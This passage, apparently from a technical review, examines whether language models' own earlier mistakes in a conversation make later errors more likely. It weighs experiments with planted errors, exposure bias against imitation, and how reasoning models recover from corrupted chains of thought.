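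But Şenol's account of Mistral-7B makes it doubtful that mistakes were the cause. At every turn, the model had to either give a final answer or say that it needed more information. When it could see its own earlier replies, it tended to keep asking for more information at the last turn, even though it had everything. Most of the problems had no definite answer until the last piece of information arrived, so asking for more had usually been correct. The model seems to have continued that pattern after it stopped being correct.

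This case matters to the sceptic because it would count as harm from the history in an experiment that only compares runs with and without the model's replies, even though no earlier error was needed to produce it.

### An air traffic controller that says "Roger"

Replacing a model's replies with correct ones comes closer to testing the effect of its mistakes. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, transcribed the radio traffic of a small plane flying around San Francisco Bay. Nine models played the controller over 36 turns, with the pilot's lines fixed. In one condition each model saw its own earlier transmissions, and in the other it saw the real controller's instead. The researchers tried five prompts, from a bare description of the role to a long list of rules and examples.

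The replies were scored with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much wording two texts share in the same order. Averaged over all prompts, the correct history raised the score by 0.010 (p = 0.36), so the difference could easily be chance. The score fell by 0.003 under the simplest prompt and rose by 0.057 under the most detailed one, where it rose for all nine models (p = 0.004).

The detailed prompt had made the models so cautious that they often answered just "Roger". Each "Roger" in the context seems to have made another more likely. When the pilot needed the controller to end radar service and pass the plane on to Hayward, a model that had been repeating "Roger" said it again. With the real controller's transmissions in its context instead of its own, the model gave the handover with the right frequency. This looks like self-conditioning in a practical task, but it took an unusually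 restrictive prompt to produce it.

The evidence for "no effect" under the other prompts has limits. ROUGE-L compares each reply only with the transmission the real controller made, though other replies might have been just as correct. BLEU-1, which measures shared words regardless of order, improved with the correct history under every prompt and for every model. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, gave the models' best outputs slightly lower overall marks when the history was correct, though this difference could be chance. Its marks for avoiding made-up information fell from 2.9 to 2.4 out of 5. Models that had seen the real controller give wind readings and other data started to make up their own, so a correct history can also lead a model into mistakes.

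### A collapse over 100 turns

The sharpest decline in this literature comes from Şenol's second experiment. He built 100-turn dialogues in which the user reports events, such as deliveries to a warehouse or payments from a budget, and asks one question per turn. A program works out the exact answer each time. Şenol set the difficulty for each model based on how well it did on single turns. Each model then had 30 dialogues, with either the full history or only the current message and the program's summary of the exact state of the task.

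| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Turns 6–20 | Turns 21–100 | Summary instead, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Over all 100 turns, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher with the summary than with the full history. The gap didn't come from harder questions. In dialogues where the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy over the last 80 turns was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary.

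The gain from the summary may not come from removing the model's earlier mistakes. The summary also shortens the context and supplies a correct starting point, and the experiment can't separate these effects. Şenol himself writes that the summary "tests a mitigation, not a mechanism". Suppose a message reports that warehouse B has received 40 crates and asks how many it now holds. With the full history, the model has to find every earlier delivery and transfer, or reuse a total it gave before. With the summary, it reads the stock and adds 40. A third condition with all the user's messages and none of the model's replies would have helped, but Şenol included one only in his first experiment.

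The scoring adds to the problem because an answer counts as right only if it matches the true state of the task. Scores with the full history therefore also reflect errors carried forward from earlier answers.

The three models are also fairly weak by current standards. Şenol had to leave out Gemma 4 31B because it stayed too accurate even on his hardest questions, so it isn't clear that stronger models would collapse in the same way.

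### Four rival explanations for a decline

Before looking for causes, one should subtract what ordinary compounding predicts. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose measuring an agent's success on each stage of a task from a correct starting point, multiplying these rates to get an expected success rate, and comparing it with the success rate on the whole task:

horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

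An agent that makes each of four repairs with 80% success should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A positive residual means that the agent did worse on the full task than its success rates on the separate repairs predict. Self-conditioning could explain this, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

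A longer context, or one with irrelevant material in it, can cause mistakes even when it contains none. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), splitting a task over several turns lowered eight models' scores by an average of 36.3 percentage points. Adding a clarification that changed neither the task nor the answer lowered them by another 4.4 points. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B had to number 400 records in order. It never miscounted in 20 runs, but when the researchers put a block of irrelevant text before each record, it miscounted in all 20.

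A long run can also be the result of failure instead of its cause. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so long runs will look worse even if length does no harm.

Errors can also become more frequent late in a run because the later questions are harder. In the same 400-record task, the model also had to spot records it had seen before, and its error rate on this part rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. Part of the rise came from repeats of records from 150 or 300 steps back, which are harder to recognise and could occur only late in the run. On repeats from 5 or 40 steps back, the model did no worse in the second half, missing 4 of 100 compared with 7 of 120 in the first. Harder questions don't explain the whole rise, because the model also reported new records as old ones 39 times in the second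 half, compared with once in the first.

**Loss of the task state.** An agent can give a long series of wrong answers because it has the wrong picture of the task, without becoming more error-prone. In another test in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researcher raised the model's count by ten once, around step 100. About 16 to 20 steps later, the count was still exactly ten too high in all 20 runs, so the model was counting correctly from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count preceded each message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

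The harm may come from outside the context, such as from code the agent has already changed. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Much of that damage is in the code itself, so clearing the context wouldn't undo it.

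Counts of repeated errors in failed runs are difficult to interpret because mistakes can cluster simply because a run is hard throughout. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the failures in more than 3,100 agent runs into seven types. The accumulation of earlier errors is only one type, and the researchers name planning errors and memory failures as the main problems in long runs. Their labels are no better at establishing causes than Sinha and colleagues' counts of repeated mistakes. The category for accumulated errors includes both agents that repeatedly click the same dead button and agents that sensibly build on a false result.

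Each of the main experiments deals with some of these explanations and leaves others open.

| Experiment | Context length | Harder later questions | Lost task state | Hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: neutral replies of matched length | Ruled out, by word count | Ruled out | Open | Ruled out |
| Şenol: same messages with and without own replies | Open | Ruled out | Open | Ruled out |
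| Şenol: verified summary | Open | Ruled out | Open | Ruled out |
| Ghazanfari and colleagues: real controller's replies | Not matched | Ruled out | Open | Ruled out |
| Sinha and colleagues: planted errors at a fixed turn | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out by the marking | Ruled out |

The first four compare the same task with itself, which rules out hard runs and harder questions as explanations. They don't rule out the task state, because changing the replies also changes what the model can know about its progress. Replacing a correct transmission with a neutral one, for example, removes the record of which instructions the pilot has already received.

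### Whether planted mistakes act like natural ones

The last row of the table is the strongest, but it depends on planted mistakes rather than the model's own. Planted mistakes could act differently because they can fall anywhere, while natural ones tend to occur on questions that are hard for the model. For example, the wrong options that Nam and colleagues planted at random were often ones that the model would rarely have chosen.

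Models may also detect text that isn't theirs. When Huang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's replies with unrelated text, its output in one case included an apology and the explanation that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". This example shows that a model's response to its history can depend on how odd that history looks, although a planted answer in the usual format is much less conspicuous.

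Evidence from training suggests that planted mistakes may not be a good substitute for a model's own, even when the two are similar. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models on multiplication with planted mistakes. These covered nearly all the kinds of mistake the models made themselves, but the training still didn't teach the models to correct their own errors. This is only a reason for caution, because how mistakes in the context affect the next answer is a different question.

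Any difference between planted and natural errors could push the results either way. A model might dismiss an implausible planted answer more easily than one it had found convincing itself, in which case planted errors would understate the effect. But planting errors throughout a history might make it look like the work of a careless author, and so overstate the effect, when a natural run would contain one isolated mistake.

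### The reply from error injection

Those who think a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones have a good answer to most of the rival explanations. Sinha and colleagues varied only the share of wrong answers and kept length and difficulty the same, so neither length nor difficulty can explain a gap between their conditions. Peng and colleagues, who are otherwise strict about causal claims, accept the result as evidence that the content of the history matters beyond its length.

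A sceptic can still dispute how much this matters outside the experiment. The small average effects that Li and colleagues found don't contradict the experiment's result, because Sinha and colleagues kept all the replies and made some of them wrong, whereas neutralization removes every reply, right or wrong. Its average effect is the harm of the bad replies minus the help of the good ones, which can be close to zero even if each bad reply does a lot of damage. That average also includes harm from repeating replies that had been correct, as happened with Mistral-7B.

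An experiment that took natural runs and corrected only the wrong replies would make it easier to judge the size of the effect in ordinary use. Ghazanfari and colleagues came closest, but they replaced every reply and mostly measured wording. On a task where the models often gave the wrong instruction, a correct history made a clear difference to ROUGE-L only when the prompt had already caused the models to loop.

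## Why it might happen: unfamiliar errors or imitation

The experiments with planted mistakes show that wrong answers in the context can cause more wrong answers, but not how. One possible cause is exposure bias, the mismatch between training on correct text and generating from the model's own, possibly flawed, text. A model may handle its own mistakes badly because it has rarely had to continue from them. The other possible cause is imitation. Language models are good at continuing patterns, so after a history full of wrong answers, the most likely continuation may be another wrong answer.

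### Teacher forcing

A language model learns by predicting the next word of existing text. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which lies inland". After "is", the model may give "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra", and training then adjusts the weights to make "Canberra" more likely. For the next prediction, though, the software supplies "Canberra" whatever the model would have written. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Training minimises

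loss = −Σ log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1})

where every w is a word of the original text. When the model generates text, the words to the right of the bar are its own, so it may have to continue from "Sydney" without ever having practised doing so.

In 2015, Bengio and colleagues proposed a remedy called scheduled sampling. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, describes it as randomly mixing the model's own predictions into the contexts it trains on. He also repeats the objection that this method breaks with the statistical principle behind the training. For example, the model might have to learn that "which lies inland" follows "The capital of Australia is Sydney", although nothing in the original text supports this. Also in 2015, Ranzato and colleagues defined exposure bias as the mismatch between training and generation. They suggested that it makes errors accumulate, and used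 reinforcement learning to train the model on text it had generated itself.

### How fast errors could grow

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from imitation learning, a field that trains programs to copy an expert's behaviour. (Despite its name, the field is more relevant to exposure bias than to the imitation explanation.) For example, a program might learn to drive from recordings of a careful human who keeps the car in the middle of the lane. The recordings would rarely show how to get back from the edge, so one bad turn could put the program in a position that wasn't in its training data.

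Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this could cost. Let ε be the program's average error per step in the situations the expert gets into, and T the number of steps. In the version that Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) use in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, the total error the program adds when it acts on its own lies in the range

Tε ≤ added error ≤ T²ε

The lower limit describes a program that does no worse after a mistake than before it. For the upper limit, suppose that after its first mistake the program gets every later step wrong. It has a chance of at most about ε of making that first mistake at any given step, and a mistake at step t spoils T − t + 1 steps. Adding these up gives

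ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which is less than T²ε for any run longer than one step. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, the lower limit is 0.1 errors, this worst case gives about 5, and the upper limit is 10. In the two-state model described earlier, the lower limit corresponds to b = a, and the worst case to b = 1.

The result assumes that the error rate ε is measured only in the expert's situations and that the loss at any single step is at most 1. The lower limit also assumes that the program does no better in its own situations than in the expert's. Most importantly, the upper limit assumes the worst about what happens after a mistake. Errors can grow with the square of the length, but the argument doesn't prove that they do.

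### The dispute over small models

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether errors accumulate. They trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages of 20 to 60 words, some from real articles and some written by the model itself. If exposure bias were serious, the model should do much better after real passages, and the gap should widen as the passages get longer.

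The researchers scored the 20 words a model wrote after a real passage and divided that by the score for the 20 words it wrote after its own text. On several automatic measures of quality and variety, the ratio was at most about 1.01 and did not grow as the preceding passage got longer. Human raters, who scored each continuation from 0 to 5, rated those that followed real text only 0.02 to 0.04 points higher for quality.

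Shuffling the words of a real passage did more harm, raising the ratio to 1.06 for 20 words and 1.10 for 60. But the loss shrank as the model wrote further beyond the shuffled text. He and colleagues concluded that a model's own writing is still within its "comfort zone", and that its ability to recover may stop errors from accumulating. They also acknowledged a weakness in their test, which a model that ignored its context completely would easily pass.

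Schmidt argued on theoretical grounds that teacher forcing is not the problem. A model with enough capacity, trained in the ordinary way, could match the distribution of its training text, so there would be no mismatch between that text and its own output. He and colleagues made a similar point by showing that ordinary training minimises the distance between the real distribution and the one the model generates from. Schmidt sees exposure bias as a failure to generalise, judged by some standard other than the probability the model gives to real text. On this view, many of the proposed remedies would work, when they do, by helping the model generalise.

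Arora and colleagues found that errors do accumulate. They had the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages until each reached 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the truth, and measured how far the two models' predictions diverged at each step. The total divergence grew almost with the square of the length. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, does not capture this because it tests each prediction on a context of real text. It correlated almost perfectly with the error per step on real text (0.9997), but much less with the error per step on the model's own text (0.40).

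The growth was small relative to the possible range. When the software always chose the most likely token, accumulation put the measured total 61% above the lower limit according to the paper's table, and over 70% above it according to one of its figures. At 512 tokens, the upper limit is 512 times the lower one. The model used as a stand-in for the truth was also closely related to the model being tested, and it may be unreliable on garbled text for the same reasons.

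These results conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues chose tokens at random according to their probabilities and stopped after about 100 words. Arora and colleagues generated longer texts and found that errors accumulated most when tokens were chosen without randomness. In one example, GPT-2 repeatedly wrote that "the blockade was broken on 23 December by the British and the Americans". Adding randomness reduced the excess error to as little as 25%. It was still 39% with the same amount of randomness as He and colleagues used, so the method of choosing tokens doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies.

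All of this work used models that were small by the standards of a few years later. The smallest models in the running-sum experiment have about 34 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model Arora and colleagues used. The researchers also studied how fluent a single text remained, not whether models gave right answers over many turns.

### Continuing the record

The imitation explanation starts from in-context learning, which larger models do well. If the context contains "sea → mer, dog → chien, house →", the model continues with "maison", though its weights have not changed. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is the same ability applied to bad examples. In both cases the model produces the most likely continuation of what it has read, and the wrong totals in its history are in effect a hundred examples of getting the sum wrong.

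A simple calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how this could work. Suppose the model treats its history as the work of one of two authors. The careful one gets 1% of answers wrong and the careless one 50%. Before seeing any answers, the model gives the careless author a 1% chance. If k of the first ten answers are wrong, Bayes' rule gives

odds of the careless author = (1/99) × 50^k × (0.5/0.99)^(10 − k)

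After one wrong answer out of ten, the careless author is still very unlikely, and the expected error rate for the next answer stays at about 1%. With two wrong answers it rises to about 6%, and with three to about 46%. If the model considered a range of authors instead of two, the error rate would rise more smoothly, more like the steady decline in accuracy that Sinha and colleagues observed.

If models are imitating their earlier mistakes, a single mistake would do almost no harm to a capable model, but a history that an experimenter has filled with mistakes would do a lot. Under exposure bias, even one mistake can do harm, because it can leave the model continuing from text unlike what it saw in training.

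### Where the explanations disagree

The two explanations lead to different expectations in four situations.

| Situation | If mistakes are unfamiliar input | If the model continues a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The model is larger | Less harm, because it generalises better | As much harm or more, because it picks up patterns better |
| The mistakes are ones it would never make | More harm, with new mistakes of any kind | It repeats those particular mistakes |
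| The history is correct but repetitive | No harm | It gets stuck on the same answers or phrases |
| The text presents the mistakes as someone else's | The same harm, because the text is just as odd | Less harm, because the record isn't its own |

The evidence on size mostly counts against the simple version of exposure bias. Even the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested got worse as the share of wrong answers rose. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Contextual Drag*, where they showed 11 models one or two wrong attempts at a problem and asked for a new solution. They used problems that good models solve only some of the time. On 132 graduate-level science questions, one wrong attempt lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 48% to 27% and Qwen3-32B's from 58% to 34%, so the larger model lost slightly more. OpenAI's GPT-OSS showed the opposite pattern, with the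 20-billion-parameter version falling from 47% to 17% and the 120-billion-parameter version from 58% to 36%. Models of different sizes can also differ in their training, so size alone may not explain either result.

Mistakes that a model would be unlikely to make itself give clearer evidence of imitation. Nam and colleagues planted wrong options at random, and the models often went on to choose those same options. If the planted mistakes had only confused the models, their errors should have been more varied. How reliably a model answered a question in a fresh conversation was also a poor predictor of how well it would do after the planted mistakes, and models could get even questions they normally answered correctly wrong.

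He and colleagues' results with shuffled passages are evidence against imitation. A model that imitated its context would have followed jumbled words with more jumbled words, but theirs went back to writing ordinary sentences. Perhaps such a small model was too weak at in-context learning to pick up the pattern. Scrambled text is also much further from normal writing than a wrong answer in a neat format, so the two experiments may involve different problems.

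Exposure bias has the most trouble explaining why models go wrong after repetitive histories that contain no mistakes. Nam and colleagues found that correct answers in the context also narrowed a model's later answers. Mistral-7B kept asking for more information after it had everything it needed, and the models playing an air traffic controller got stuck repeating "Roger". Cheng and colleagues found that the same tendency can help, since correct attempts in the context generally improved a model's answers.

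### Whose mistake it is

If a model tends to continue in line with its own earlier text, it should matter who appears to have made the mistake. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's reply already begins "The answer is 3". Other problems included school-level maths with planted errors and solutions in which a language model had made real mistakes.

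Tsui calls the difference between the two cases the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when it is the user's)

If a model reached the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot would be 65%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both commercial models. These models often fail to correct errors in their own replies that they could correct in a user's message.

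This fits both the imitation explanation and a subtler form of exposure bias. Chat models learn from replies that are mostly correct, while users' messages contain plenty of mistakes, so an error is more unfamiliar in the model's own reply than in a user's message, even if the words are identical. Tsui's data on training support this reading. In five widely used collections of example conversations, at least half the examples contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that could introduce a correction. Collections of text from reasoning models contained many such words. A model trained on the first kind has therefore had very few examples of a reply that corrects itself.

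This formula isn't informative for a model's natural errors. Tsui used mistakes that a model had made and left uncorrected, so its accuracy on them in its own reply was zero by definition. When he presented these mistakes as the user's, the models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. For most of the rest, it is unclear whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Planted errors may therefore exaggerate how often changing the label would help in practice. Tsui's models also met their own error partway through a reply, whereas in the running-sum task the mistakes are in earlier, finished replies.

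Whether a wrong answer is labeled as the model's own or the user's affects copying less than it affects correction. In Nam and colleagues' geometry test, a wrong suggestion from the user did about as much harm as the model's own supposed mistakes. On code, a single wrong suggestion from the user lowered success by 45%, more than five turns of the model's own wrong solutions did. Models may follow users partly because their training rewards agreement, so these results aren't a clean test of either explanation. But they do show that wrong answers can mislead a model even when they aren't its own.

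Telling a model that an answer is wrong doesn't remove the tendency to imitate it either. Cheng and colleagues labelled the earlier attempt as incorrect and warned the models against copying it, but accuracy still fell substantially on most of their tests. In the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers to make 24, they represented each solution as a tree and counted the changes separating one solution from another. With 1, 4, 7 and 8, the wrong attempt (8 + 4) × (7 − 1) is one change away from the correct (8 − 4) × (7 − 1). Solutions written after seeing a wrong attempt were closer to it in structure than solutions written from scratch, even when the models had been told it was wrong.

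That is a problem for the two-author picture, since an attempt marked as wrong would naturally be followed by a better one. Imitation here seems to work at a lower level, where the structure of the earlier attempt shapes the new attempt whatever the model concludes about the earlier one.

### Inside the model

Researchers have looked for these effects inside the models in two groups of experiments. The first concerns attention, the process by which a model gives different weights to earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that agents attend especially to the matching position in their earlier replies. When writing the tenth token of a reply, for example, a model attends mostly to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. As a run got longer, attention to the model's own replies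 rose, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

Attention to matching positions in earlier replies is what one would expect from a model that uses those replies as templates. But attention weights don't show how the model uses the information it attends to. Agents also tend to write every reply in the same format, which would line up matching positions even if the copying were harmless. Wan and colleagues trained a model to prefer the actions it chose with a shorter history, and this reduced the matching-position attention and improved the agents' scores. Both changed together, so the result doesn't establish that one caused the other.

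Tsui's evidence is more direct, though it covers only two families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. He recorded the model's activations at the last token of an error, once with the error in the user's message and once in the model's reply, and averaged the difference. Shifting the activations in this direction during generation made the model more likely to correct errors in its own reply. The model therefore represents whose turn it is in a way that affects whether it corrects itself. Because the label and the position in the conversation changed together, Tsui claims only that the conversational role matters, not that the model recognises its own authorship.

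Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and seems to work through a largely separate mechanism. The model therefore probably has no single mechanism that determines whether it corrects an error. A theoretical paper, *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), instead attributes the blind spot to the way attention carries an error forward from one step to the next.

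### Which explanation fits better

For current chat models working over many turns, the evidence favours imitation. Exposure bias doesn't explain why correct answers narrow later ones, or why a model would choose the same option that an experimenter picked at random. It is a better explanation for badly garbled text, and perhaps for small models, although even there the measured accumulation of errors was modest.

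Unfamiliar errors and imitation could also work together at different points in a run. If training text rarely shows an author correcting a mistake, a model gets little practice at repairing its own, which is close to the exposure-bias researchers' idea. An unrepaired error then stays in the context, where the model can imitate it. However, most of the evidence for imitation comes from models repeating a particular answer or phrase. That kind of copying can't explain the running-sum results, and Sinha and colleagues offer in-context learning only as a possible explanation.

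A variant of the experiment could help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose every wrong total in the history were exactly ten more than the sum of the previous total and the new number. A model that imitates its earlier errors should start adding an extra ten too, while a model that is less accurate because the input is unfamiliar should produce some totals that are too high and others that are too low.

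## Do models trained to reason resist it?

Making a model work out each answer before giving it might keep it from continuing a pattern of mistakes in its context. Developers train thinking models, also called reasoning models, to do this by writing out a chain of thought before they reply. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as a correct final answer. The best evidence that these models resist self-conditioning comes from the running-sum task.

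### Level accuracy after a hundred wrong answers

Sinha and colleagues repeated their experiment with rewritten histories on Qwen3 models that reasoned before each reply. This time accuracy at turn 100 stayed level, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues have become more careful about how they describe this. In the abstract of their first version, they wrote that "recent thinking models do not self-condition". In their abstract for the NeurIPS conference, they wrote that thinking models "self-condition less". In the abstract of the March 2026 version, they wrote that thinking "mitigates" the effect, but in the main text they still wrote that thinking "fixes" it.

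The weaker wordings suit the evidence better. All the thinking models in this test belong to one family, and the test covers one kind of step at one point in the run. Elsewhere in the paper, models that were almost perfect over 100 turns became less accurate in longer runs, so level accuracy at turn 100 may not last.

### Training or tidying

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may weaken a model's tendency to produce the most likely continuation and direct it towards getting the task right. Or the models may be protected because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they think about each new turn independently. The researchers read some of the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to the answers from earlier turns.

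Both explanations are incomplete. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off, and the same weights resisted the wrong answers only with reasoning on. If reinforcement learning had changed how the model treats its context in general, the model should resist wrong answers in both modes. Perhaps the training only has this effect while the model is reasoning.

Deleting old reasoning from the history can't protect a model by itself. The models that answered at once also saw only bare totals in their history, and those totals lowered their accuracy. The thinking models differed in that they reasoned about the current turn. Deletion may still be necessary, because a history full of faulty reasoning gives the model much more to imitate than a list of wrong numbers does.

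Most of Anthropic's current models keep earlier reasoning in the context by default, so the Qwen3 result may not carry over to them if the protection depends on removing that reasoning. The same issue arises within a single task, since an agent may reason before each of dozens of tool calls. If the software keeps that reasoning between calls, the agent reads its own mistaken arguments throughout the task. Removing it brings the agent closer to the situation that Sinha and colleagues tested. Running the same experiment with the reasoning left in the history would show how much removal matters.

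### Starting the sum again

The result may also depend on the model being able to recompute the total at every turn, though this is an inference from the task's design that Sinha and colleagues did not test. At turn 100, the context still contains the dictionary and every word the user has named, so a model that reasons at length could look up all hundred words and add their values without using its earlier totals. Mistakes in those totals would then have no effect on its answer.

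Some thinking models can add that many numbers. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words each model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

But turn accuracy counts against this reading, because it takes the last total as given. A model that always started over would score close to zero if every earlier total was wrong.

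If the researchers marked the replies by their own definition, the thinking models must have read the last total and added to it correctly, so their reasoning ignored older answers but not the latest one. If they marked the replies against the true total, the models must have recomputed the sum. Recomputing is less likely for Qwen3, because the thinking models often made mistakes when the researchers told them to recalculate the whole sum at every turn.

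The two readings lead to different expectations outside the experiment. A model that updates a wrong total correctly is resisting the pattern of errors, and it might do so on other tasks too. A model that recomputes the total from the start is protected only as long as the user's messages contain everything it needs. Recomputing wouldn't help an agent that has edited the wrong file or sent a message to the wrong person, because rereading its instructions can't undo the action.

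### Why ordinary chain of thought didn't help

Developers can also get a model to reason without special training by adding an instruction such as "Think step by step before answering" and a few worked examples. Sinha and colleagues tried this on Gemma3 models, but accuracy still fell as the share of wrong earlier answers rose.

When the researchers left the reasoning out of the history, as they did for the thinking models, the Gemma3 models stopped reasoning after a few turns. Their context contained only bare answers, and they imitated these earlier replies despite the instruction. The researchers therefore had to keep all the earlier reasoning in the history, which uses up the context window, the limit on how much text a model can read at once.

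Planting mistakes was also more difficult. Changing only the final total puts a wrong answer after correct reasoning, and a model that reads a hundred such contradictions might learn to distrust its reasoning, which would be a different effect from the one under study. The researchers instead tried using a program to generate faulty reasoning that matched the wrong answer. Each step can go wrong in the lookup or in the addition, so a fully controlled experiment would have to vary the kind, number and place of the mistakes. Accuracy still fell with the generated reasoning, but the researchers limited their main analysis to thinking models and models that answer immediately.

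Gemma3 with chain of thought and Qwen3 with thinking therefore differ in three ways: they come from different developers, only the Qwen3 models were trained to think at length before they answer, and only they had their old reasoning deleted. The comparison can't show which difference protected Qwen3.

Şenol's 100-turn dialogues give another reason to doubt that written reasoning is enough to prevent the problem. His three models were not thinking models, but their replies contained reasoning. The coherence of that reasoning, measured by how often one step contradicted the next, fell far less than accuracy did. For GPT-4o-mini only, he also sampled several replies from the same context, and these became more alike as accuracy collapsed. A model can reason coherently from a wrong total, and the reasoning then shows no sign of the mistake.

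### Mistakes inside the current reasoning

All of this concerns wrong answers in earlier turns. A thinking model also writes thousands of words of reasoning before a reply, and any mistake in them stays in its context until the reply is finished. A model could ignore its old answers and still be misled by a mistake in its current reasoning.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven models, of which only QwQ and R1 were thinking models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, changed something in that opening, such as an operator or the place of a decimal point, and the first model then continued as though it had written the whole passage itself. The table gives the share of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems,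 and on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K, no planted error | GSM8K, planted error | MATH-500, no planted error | MATH-500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
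| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| R1 (671B) | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

Silver and colleagues report that every model except R1 got meaningfully worse. The average fall was 78.1 percentage points for the three models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and 41.7 points for the larger ones without R1. These two averages seem to come from different benchmarks. The first matches GSM8K, where the larger models lost 45.1 points on average, and the second matches GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K. R1 also fell on GSM-Symbolic, from 98.4% to 80.0%.

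We can't tell from these falls how much self-conditioning there is within a chain of thought. In one problem, Eliza works 45 hours, earning $10 an hour for the first 40 and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The planted error changes 1.2 to 1.5. A model that does every later step correctly then gets $475 instead of $460, which is error propagation rather than self-conditioning. Llama 3.3 70B calculated with 1.5, then wrote that the multiplier in the problem was 1.2 and corrected itself. The experiment measures how often models make such corrections, but not whether the planted error makes a new mistake more likely.

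The two thinking models repaired errors well for their size. QwQ solved more problems after a planted error than two models with more than twice as many parameters, though on MATH-500 it kept only slightly more of its original accuracy than Llama did. Its advantage also depended on the style of the text. QwQ solved 66.4% of the GSM8K problems when it had written the opening itself, but only 24.0% when another model had written it, and in those cases it often didn't check its work as it usually does. R1 did almost as well with another model's opening as with its own.

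Silver and colleagues warn that their planted errors may be unusually easy to spot because another model made them. They also had to rely on commercial services to have each model continue a text it had supposedly begun, and couldn't confirm that this worked properly for every model.

### Larger tests of recovery

The most favourable evidence comes from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). The researchers altered the reasoning of nine open thinking models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through each model's own chain. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and random characters. Each model then finished the chain eight times, and it counted as robust on that problem if at least five of the eight answers were right.

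By this measure, the models recovered almost every time in most conditions. Larger models did better, and changes near the start did more harm than changes near the end. The models often briefly expressed doubt as they recovered, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Accuracy fell when the researchers had another model paraphrase the reasoning, which kept its content but removed much of the doubt. Recovery also took more computation, since noise or planted errors could more than triple the length of the reasoning.

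The scores are high partly because the researchers kept only problems that all nine models had solved, so that any failure would come from the change they had made. On such problems a model can usually find the answer again from any point in its reasoning. Scores would probably be lower on problems near the limit of a model's ability. Von Recum and colleagues also cite work by Yang and colleagues in which thinking models struggled to recover from a misleading opening, though the models had not written that opening themselves.

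Several of the nine models learned to reason through distillation, which trained them to copy the written reasoning of a model trained with reinforcement learning. These models also recover, which suggests that a model can learn to do so from examples. Reinforcement learning therefore seems less essential, though this doesn't settle what protects Qwen3 from its earlier answers.

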